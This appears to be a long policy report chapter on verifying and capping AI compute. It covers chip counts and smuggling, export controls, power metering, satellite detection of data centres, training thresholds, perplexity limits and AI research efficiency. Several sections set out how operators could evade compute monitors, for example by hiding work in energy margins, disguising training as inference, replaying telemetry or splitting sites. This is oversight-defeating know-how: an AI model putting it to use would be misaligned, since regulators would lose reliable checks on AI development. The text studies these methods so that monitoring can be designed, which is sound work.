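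The world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview. The agent figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. A regulator who held 8-bit computing capacity constant could therefore still see the supply of AI labor rise, because newer chips suit agents better.

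### How many chips there are and who has them

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's later smuggling report treats 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

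Epoch AI finds that the capacity chipmakers sell each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If sales kept growing at that rate through 2026, the stock would reach roughly 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. This is a rough extrapolation, but it fits well enough with the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

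By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This concentration makes chips easier to count, since these five companies' records would cover most of them.

It helps less with counting what AI developers have, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

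| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals show the limits of public information. If a treaty had capped each developer at 1.5 million chips, nobody outside Google could have known whether DeepMind was complying. The five developers together used about 6.1 million chips, well under a third of the world's stock.

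Of the compute sold since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. These shares describe where the chips are, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that people elsewhere can use many of these machines through the cloud.

### Smuggling and remote rental

The best evidence on how reliable chip counts are when people try to evade them comes from China. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips there since October 2022, which has given smugglers a strong incentive to get around the restrictions.

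Epoch AI estimated the total compute smuggled into China in two ways. The first method adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and scales them up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate is 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by how much each sells, and its median is 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the AI compute in China, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

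The agreement between the methods is encouraging, although both draw on some of the same news investigations. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured directly. Epoch AI assumes investigators find about 25% of diverted chips, within a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Converting chip counts to H100-equivalents adds further error. Epoch AI's figure is 23% higher than an earlier estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk when both count chips, and 47% higher when both count H100-equivalents. The gap widens because Epoch AI thinks more of the smuggled chips were recent models. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a more recent and higher figure, reporting that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power in late 2025,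 that would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

Trade records offer another check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Mismatches like this can't prove smuggling, but they are easy to look for and hard for a smuggler to remove from both countries' records.

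In one prominent case, counting chips on site hasn't settled how many a company has. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) notes that Nvidia later reported finding "substantially" all of the rest in other warehouses, without giving a number, and that two of the eight data center operators it had named denied having the servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips. Nvidia had its own sales records and a cooperative customer, but a year later outsiders still can't confirm the count.

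Megaspeed also rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. A regulator who counts chips by country would attribute the rented ones to the countries that host them, not to China.

A third source lies outside the US-linked supply chain. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least on rated performance, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The amounts are still modest by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest data center in the world. But as Chinese production grows, American companies' sales records will cover a smaller share of the world's AI chips.

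### Export controls, registries and location checks in late 2026

The US both loosened and tightened its chip export controls during 2026. In January, the Commerce Department began to review license applications for chips such as the H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Grunewald thinks only about 40,000 H200s have reached mainland China since the US allowed those sales.

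In November the department closed part of the rental gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that supplies significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already supply such companies have 90 days to get a license. Exporters also need a license for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to show that an unfamiliar customer's chip is harmless.

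"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, at one data center or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. The hypothetical developer has more than 1,300 times that many. So the government is prepared to count in quite small units, but a chip count alone isn't enough to apply the rule. Data centers must also find out who ultimately owns their customers, and somebody has to know what the chips are doing, because the rule exempts recommendation systems run by online retailers and social media companies.

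Sastry and colleagues suggested an international registry of AI chips. The records that exist in late 2026 are piecemeal, and include license applications, exporters' reports on some sales to American-owned sites, and chipmakers' own records. IFP recommended in August that the Bureau of Industry and Security maintain its visibility into US chip sales. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor compute without another country's cooperation.

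Location checks are further along. Nvidia now requires neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for government audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia announced this on November 30, three days before its chief executive was due to testify in the Senate.

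The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering as part of the annual defense bill in November, would require a way to track advanced chips. The draft allows inspections, company attestations or "pings", in which the chip signals its location. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls Nvidia's staff telling him privately that tracking was feasible. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

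A server at a known place can estimate how far away a chip could be by pinging it and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance. A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the server. This can rule out a distant country but isn't precise enough to distinguish neighboring buildings. Even a chip in the right building may be working for a customer on another continent.

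### What a cap on chips would limit

If all these counts were accurate, a cap on new chips would slow AI research sharply at first. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so a developer that had planned to grow at that rate but got no new chips for a year would end the year with a third of the compute it had planned on. If AI did all of the developer's research, the production function in the previous section implies that the research would then proceed at a third of the planned pace.

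Better software would then start to offset the cap. If algorithms again become three times as efficient each year, the developer's effective compute would triple annually instead of rising ninefold. On a logarithmic scale, the cap would halve the growth rate, or cut it further if a shortage of large experiments also slowed algorithmic progress.

A cap on the number of chips doesn't account for improvements in hardware. In AI 2027's older forecast, each year's chips are 1.35 times as powerful as the previous year's. Google's TPU shipments have recently improved faster than that. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, unit sales rose about 65% while the total computing power sold doubled, so power per chip rose by roughly a fifth in three months, partly because of a one-time switch to a newer model. A cap in H100-equivalents would account for these gains in computing power, but not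 for improvements in memory.

Moving chips from one use to another is faster than any of these, and took OpenAI about a week after it restricted Astra. Chips can also move between companies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents, so even if chip production had stopped then, it could in principle have grown twelvefold by outbidding others for existing chips. In practice, rents would have soared long before then. Still, a cap on production would not hold back a rich developer for long unless it came with a limit on how much any one developer may use.

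Developers seem to have less incentive than smugglers to cheat on such a limit. To hide a tenth of its chips, the hypothetical developer would need a secret site drawing about 110 megawatts, and staff and suppliers who kept quiet. Renting chips through intermediaries or classifying research as customer service would be easier, and neither would show up in a chip count.

Chips already in service are the slowest part of the system to change. Owners disagree about how long chips last, but suppose they last six years and the stock had been tripling every year before all sales stopped. Three years later, only chips that were at least three years old when sales stopped would have reached retirement age. They would make up one twenty-seventh of the stock, or about 4%. The loss would reach 11% after four years and a third after five. The remaining two thirds would wear out in the sixth year.

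## Energy: what power use reveals

Measuring power use mostly leaves out chips sitting unused in a warehouse, which a chip count would include, because a chip draws little power until somebody runs it. Nearly all the electricity a running chip uses turns into heat, so a large AI site needs a lot of cooling equipment. It also needs a substation and usually generators, and its owner can't easily hide all this equipment. An outsider who has lost track of a shipment of chips may therefore still be able to find the building they went to, though it is harder to work out how much computing happens inside.

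### From operations to gigawatts

An H100 at full load draws about 700 watts, which works out at about 0.35 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each 8-bit operation. The rest of the site uses more power than the chips do. Epoch AI estimates the overheads from Nvidia's server designs and industry figures on cooling and power losses. Applied to the hypothetical developer, as if its million H100-equivalents were all actual H100s, they give:

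| What the power covers | Multiplier | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | – | 700 MW |
| Whole servers | 1.53 | 1,071 MW |
| All computing equipment, including network switches | 1.14 | 1,221 MW |
| Whole site, including cooling and power losses | 1.4 | 1,709 MW |

Newer chips need less power for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives estimates for three large American sites and Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia that show how much the choice of chip matters. "IT power" is the power for all computing equipment, excluding cooling.

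| Site (chip owner) | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT power for a million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 809 MW |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 845 MW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,268 MW |
| Horinger (Huawei) | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2,099 MW |

With chips like Abilene's, the developer would need about 1.1 gigawatts for the whole site instead of 1.7. On average, the world's AI chips use an amount of power per unit of computing capacity between those two cases. Epoch AI estimated that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

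Suppose an inspector knows only that a site can draw 1.13 gigawatts. Dividing by 1.4 gives 809 megawatts of IT power. That could support a million H100-equivalents if the chips are like Abilene's, but only about 385,000 if they are like Horinger's. If the inspector also had to estimate the IT power from photographs, with an error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the range would widen to between 275,000 and 1.4 million. Knowing who owns the chips would narrow the range a great deal.

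All these figures describe what the chips could do at full load. A site drawing half its rated power might have half its chips switched off, or it might have all of them running but waiting for data from memory.

### How much work an energy total can hide

Even a perfect record of energy use wouldn't be enough to calculate the number of operations, because the energy per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured a 25-fold range on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules per operation. Most of the spread came from the number format, but multiplying zeros also took about half as much energy as multiplying the most demanding numbers.

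A dishonest operator can hide extra work by using as little energy as possible for its declared work. The inspector has to allow for an honest operator using more energy for the same work, so the dishonest one can use the difference for something else. Declared work in 16-bit numbers took from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, while a hidden 8-bit operation took as little as 0.51. The difference is therefore enough for (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51, or about 2.1, hidden operations per declared one. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power lets the operator hide a bit more, equal to 0.26 of the chip's declared capacity.

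Hidden work also needs time on the chip. If declared work takes up a fraction h of capacity, hidden work can't exceed the smaller of 2.1h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h), measured as a multiple of the operations the chip could do in 16-bit format over the whole period. The second limit has a factor of 2 because the A100 does 8-bit work twice as fast as 16-bit work. The two limits are equal at h = 0.42, where the operator could hide 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity.

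Perhaps no real schedule reaches that bound, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed one that hides at least 0.41 of capacity. Extra restrictions help much more than a better meter would. The bound falls to 0.059 if the inspector can rerun the declared work at a known clock speed and voltage and certain other conditions hold. Nobody has tested whether that figure holds for a whole fleet. If it did, it would still leave the hypothetical developer room to hide the work of about 59,000 H100-equivalents.

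### Finding sites from outside

Epoch AI looks for data centers in news reports, company statements and satellite images. According to its *Methodology*, cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Grid operators sometimes announce large new connections. In the US, owners normally need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often list each generator's capacity.

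To estimate a site's power, the analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and calculate cooling capacity with a formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. They divide cooling capacity by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get IT power.

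Epoch AI thinks such an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. For one Microsoft building in Wisconsin, the formula gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Other evidence can catch such mistakes. For part of Colossus 2, Epoch AI compared a company filing that gave at least 830 megawatts with estimates of 850 megawatts from the cooling equipment and 900 megawatts from the gas turbines.

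Heat also helps show whether a site is running. Drones with thermal cameras can detect it, and satellite images sometimes show vapor above the cooling towers or blurred colors where fans are turning. At Horinger, the analysts concluded from spinning fans and parked cars that a second building had opened by May 2026. They had held off in March, when they saw no vapor and a crane still stood over the building.

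As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate. The database is weakest on sites below 100 megawatts, which are less likely to attract attention but could together hold a lot of compute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis also has a model based on satellite images, but sells it to companies instead of publishing it.

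Analysts looking at photographs can mistake ordinary data centers for AI sites, and vice versa. Ordinary data centers usually have less cooling for their size, and Epoch AI excludes one of Horinger's three zones on that basis. But Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. Photographs also can't show which company is renting the chips or whether it is using them for research.

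### Telling training from inference

More detailed power records can show what kind of work the chips are doing. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then exchange results, and power use drops during each exchange. This cycle repeats about once a second. Chips that answer users' requests don't share a cycle like this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites Meta's training of Llama 3.1, which made the data center's power use jump by tens of megawatts.

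The best direct measurements come from a single H200, a close relative of the H100. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the chip's power cables and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

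They then disguised training in four ways, such as mixing it with inference. A classifier trained on three of the disguises and tested on the fourth caught it at least 99% of the time, with one exception. That disguise used LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the model, and hid the updates among inference requests. Detection fell to 48–88%, but an extra rule that looks for the brief dip in power when the model's parameters update raised it to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so using them for long would cause substantial delays.

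Chips also report their own power use, along with temperature, clock speed and other readings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier on nine such readings taken once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp report that its accuracy averaged 98.2% across twenty families of disguise, but was only 42.6% in the hardest case. A bigger problem is that the readings pass through software the operator controls, so the operator could replay readings recorded during an innocent workload.

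Another approach is to record the permitted work and flag anything that doesn't resemble it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on an H200 with a small model. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The method depends on the initial recordings containing only permitted work. When Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed every window of one kind of hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work.

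Because attaching a probe to every chip would be a large undertaking, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one meter for a whole data center. Their program follows the once-a-second rhythm in power use as it speeds up and slows down. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. With one-second averaging, detection dropped to 32%, so ordinary utility bills would be no use.

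Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step often defeated the program. The best version concealed training in 73% of five-minute recordings, though 87% of runs using it still triggered an alarm within a day. It also needed 93% more compute to train a small test model to the same standard. A battery that evens out the load might hide training without slowing it, and an operator might install one anyway to protect the grid. An inspector could then put another meter between the battery and the chips. Permitted work with a regular cycle, such as processing a large batch of prompts, could cause false alarms.

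These experiments suggest that power monitoring could help enforce a rule against large training runs, although the evidence for whole data centers is entirely simulated. They are less encouraging for detecting automated research, because the simulation treated small training runs as normal background, and many research experiments are small training runs. Research agents run on inference, so their power use would probably look much like that of a service for customers.

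### Power limits and chip efficiency

A fixed limit on power wouldn't fix the amount of compute, because hardware keeps getting more efficient. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the doubling time for operations per watt at about two years. The power of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, while Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Those rates equal 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth a year, and the ratio between them, about 1.4, fits well with the 40% annual gain in efficiency.

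Freezing the largest site's power would thus cut the growth of its compute from about 3.3-fold a year to 1.4-fold. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would still grow about fourfold a year. To hold raw compute constant, a regulator would have to lower the power limit by 29% every year.

Growth under a power limit is also expensive. If the hypothetical developer had a million H100s and a limit of 1.7 gigawatts, it could replace them with chips like Abilene's and reach about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This would cost about $32 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion in computing hardware per gigawatt of IT power, and the developer would have to switch off a million working chips. Better cooling would be cheaper but would add less capacity. Cutting the last overhead in the first table from 1.4 to 1.2, the value Epoch AI assumes for companies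 such as Google and Amazon, would free enough power for 17% more chips.

Taxing electricity would probably do much less than rationing it. Ostrovsky points out in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that energy costs little compared with the chips, so a company that can afford the chips can generally afford the power too.

Companies can also generate their own power. Ostrovsky describes how xAI, now SpaceXAI, used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. A limit on grid connections would not cover such a site, but satellites can photograph the turbines, and owners in the US need air permits for them.

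Splitting up a site would be a better way to avoid attention. A 1.13-gigawatt site divided into twelve would need about 94 megawatts at each location, just below the size at which Epoch AI's coverage gets patchy. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, although it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Research agents would be easier to spread out than a training run because most don't need to exchange data every second. A cap would therefore have to cover a developer's total power use across all its sites, including rented ones.

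### Stopping construction

A moratorium on new data centers would limit sites directly, and inspectors could check it more easily than a cap on power. Free satellite images, though not very sharp, show cleared land and new roofs, and it would be very hard to build a gigawatt site without either. But the images can't show an owner replacing the chips in an existing building.

A ban's effect on AI progress would depend heavily on whether it covered projects already under way. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a ban on new projects alone could take that long to reduce the supply of compute. OpenAI's Stargate program had 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026, but six more US sites were under construction, and Epoch AI projected a total of more than 9 gigawatts by 2029. Exempting projects like these would allow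 several more years of growth, while halting them would slow AI research much sooner but strand a great deal of investment.

IFP gives a recently proposed ban on AI data centers as an example of the "draconian" measures that could follow if the public became alarmed about automated research. It objects that a ban would slow AI research but also prevent people from using new computing power to solve other problems. IFP would rather move compute from the riskiest research to safety work and practical uses, and it asks Congress to ensure companies can build data centers in America.

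A moratorium on construction could even lead a developer to shift compute into capabilities research. If the hypothetical developer couldn't expand, it could protect its research by taking chips away from customers and safety work. Moving all of that 34% to capabilities research would increase its research compute by half without any new buildings. The moratorium wouldn't prevent this, but the developer would lose its revenue from customers, which is a strong reason not to go that far.

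## Training runs and experiments: size and number

Power meters are best at detecting large training runs, which legislators have already singled out. The EU, California and New York all decide which models need extra oversight partly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Developers who exceed the threshold take on duties, such as assessing the model's risks or publishing a safety plan, but none of the three caps the number of operations. A regulator who wanted to slow AI progress could turn the same threshold into a limit.

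### Counting the operations in a training run

A dense model uses all its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for every token of text. The usual estimate for such a model is:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To predict a token, a model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or about 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

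Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise, and the example model is above that threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their threshold at 10^26, which the example model would reach only with 83 trillion training tokens. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A sparse model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token needs a quarter as many operations as the dense example to train on the same number of tokens.

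An auditor can also use hardware figures to convert a training run's operations into chip-hours and dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining reaches 15–35% of a chip's peak speed and that a chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes 80 million chip-hours at 35% of that speed and 187 million at 15%, and costs between $120 million and $560 million. The hypothetical developer uses 15.84 million H100-equivalent hours a day for capabilities research, so at 35% of peak speed the run would take about five days of that compute.

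### Why the count says less than it used to

The 10^26 threshold already seems to miss some of the strongest models. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had each used less training compute than the threshold, many of them far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

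Reinforcement learning is one reason the link between the size of a training run and the model's capability has weakened. After pretraining a model on text, developers have it attempt problems and reward the attempts that succeed. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. California's law counts the operations used in this stage, but for a while they seem to have added more capability than the same number of pretraining operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to return to larger runs after working out how to scale up the later stages of training, so the link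 may have recovered somewhat since.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, makes the count even less reliable. A 20-billion-parameter model that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs only 1.2 × 10^24 operations, about an eighth of the EU threshold, however much compute was used to train the larger model. New York's legislature addressed this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

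Better algorithms have a similar effect on every model. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress makes training about 3.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about 22 months, and a fixed limit on operations would permit ten times as much effective training. Finally, a trained model can often do better by thinking for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to the count of training operations.

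### Limiting pretraining loss instead

If a developer makes its algorithms twice as efficient and trains with the same number of operations, its model will have a lower pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes basing shared safety standards on this loss, expressed as perplexity. Loss is an outcome of training rather than an input. A perplexity of 5 means that a model is on average as uncertain about the next token as it would be with five equally likely options. Developers would agree on a perplexity level and commit not to go below it until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

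OpenAI published its own figures for 13 models, measured on text from its codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. A count of operations would show that change only to the extent that larger runs caused it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute as a basis for pacing, because much of the speed-up in AI research seems to come from efficiency. (The test set is small, and at least one outside researcher suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact.)

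Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the company's own loss curve and some reservations. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A limit on it would therefore encourage developers to get more out of that stage, which has alignment problems of its own. The limit also might not prevent developers from building a superhuman AI researcher. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn one into such a researcher.

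Perplexity is also easier to fake than an operation count. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z, and so has infinite perplexity on ordinary text. Auditors would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one, such as an odd change in how the model divides text into tokens. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit if a competent third party enforced it.

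### What counts as one experiment

Most training runs never produce a released model, because developers use them to test ideas. Comparing a new order of training text with the old one takes at least two runs, which could count as one experiment or two. Repeating both runs with five random seeds makes ten, and a short script can put all ten into a single job. A developer would therefore merge runs to stay under a cap on the number of experiments, or split them up to appear more active.

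Counts of experiments can mislead even when nobody has a reason to cheat. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models a set of research problems and a fixed allowance of chip time. In the main setup, one model designed the experiments and another wrote the code. When Claude Opus 4.8 did both jobs, it carried out about three times as many training runs but scored its work half as often, and the quality of its research was statistically indistinguishable from that in the main setup. An inspector would have seen activity roughly triple or halve, depending on whether they counted training runs or scored results.

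Measuring chip-hours avoids most of the ambiguity in counting runs. Ten runs of 100 chip-hours use the same amount as one run of 1,000, however the developer labels them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log the chip type and hours used for every job, then convert the total into a common unit such as H100-equivalents.

Chip-hours still don't determine how much arithmetic is done. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while people or agents decide what to try next. A developer that raised the average speed of its experiments from 15% to 35% of the chips' peak would do 2.3 times as much arithmetic in the same chip-hours. But the developer could make that gain only once, and a regulator could allow for it in advance.

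### How much compute goes to experiments

Final training runs take up a fairly small part of the compute that developers spend on research and development. Denain and Wu estimated the share for three companies, using stock-market filings from MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI:

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
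|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models and falls to about 12% without their training costs. For all three companies, the rest of the money paid for synthetic data, basic research and models they never released, as well as experiments in the narrow sense. Since experiments use chips less efficiently, their share of computing operations is probably lower than their share of spending.

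These figures predate the recent surge in agent use, and no developer has published a newer breakdown. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's R&D compute spending would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, when the final training run for its flagship model shrank. That suggests an even larger share of R&D compute went to everything other than that run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

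A ban on final training runs in 2024 would thus have left nine tenths of OpenAI's research compute unrestricted. If the company had moved the other tenth into experiments, it could have run 11% more of them. Developers could also give training a bigger share of their chips. Epoch AI points out that this would let them keep making their training runs five times as large each year, for another year or two, if growth in total compute slows. A cap on experiments alone would encourage this shift toward training.

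Most of the compute goes to small experiments, which are the hardest to verify because they don't stand out in a data center's power use as large training runs do.

### Getting more out of each experiment

A fixed budget of experiment compute holds back research less if AI systems choose better experiments. The most direct attempt to measure how well they choose is TasteVal, a set of eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. The Researcher then designs the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

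Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 human experts do the same job with the same coding model and the same limits, with at least two people on each task. They then measured how much chip time each AI model and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score. If the best human attempt needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It would typically take about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 with a human expert. The multiplier of the best available models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

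Suppose the hypothetical developer spends 10 million H100-hours a day on experiments that human experts design. If Opus 5.5 took over and its advantage carried over, the same compute would be equivalent to 23 million hours a day of human-designed experiments. To cancel the gain, a regulator would have to cut the budget to 4.3 million hours a day. If the multiplier then kept doubling every three months, the regulator would have to cut the budget a further 16-fold over the next year. The 16-fold figure is very uncertain, because the confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, which implies a cut of anywhere from 130-fold to 5-fold.

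The effect is probably smaller in practice. TasteVal's tasks come with a fast, clean score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the sample was too small for the drop to be statistically significant. The multiplier also measures time saved when experiments run one after another on one chip, so it doesn't show that a developer running thousands of experiments at once could manage with fewer chips.

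A second measure from the same study, the final score after the full 40 hours, may be closer to what a cap would limit. On that measure, the best models' advantage over the weak starting solution has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. AI models have apparently become much faster at matching the expert's result without going much further beyond it. If real research works the same way, a fixed budget would limit progress more effectively than one would expect from the 2.3. However, doubling a benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean twice as much progress.

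The models' successes came from adjusting and combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the submissions, and it found none with a component that didn't already exist in the literature. But the human experts' submissions had none either, and 72% of them were combinations of published methods. The experts were better at judging results. The best of them began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it could waste a lot of compute building on results that were due to chance.

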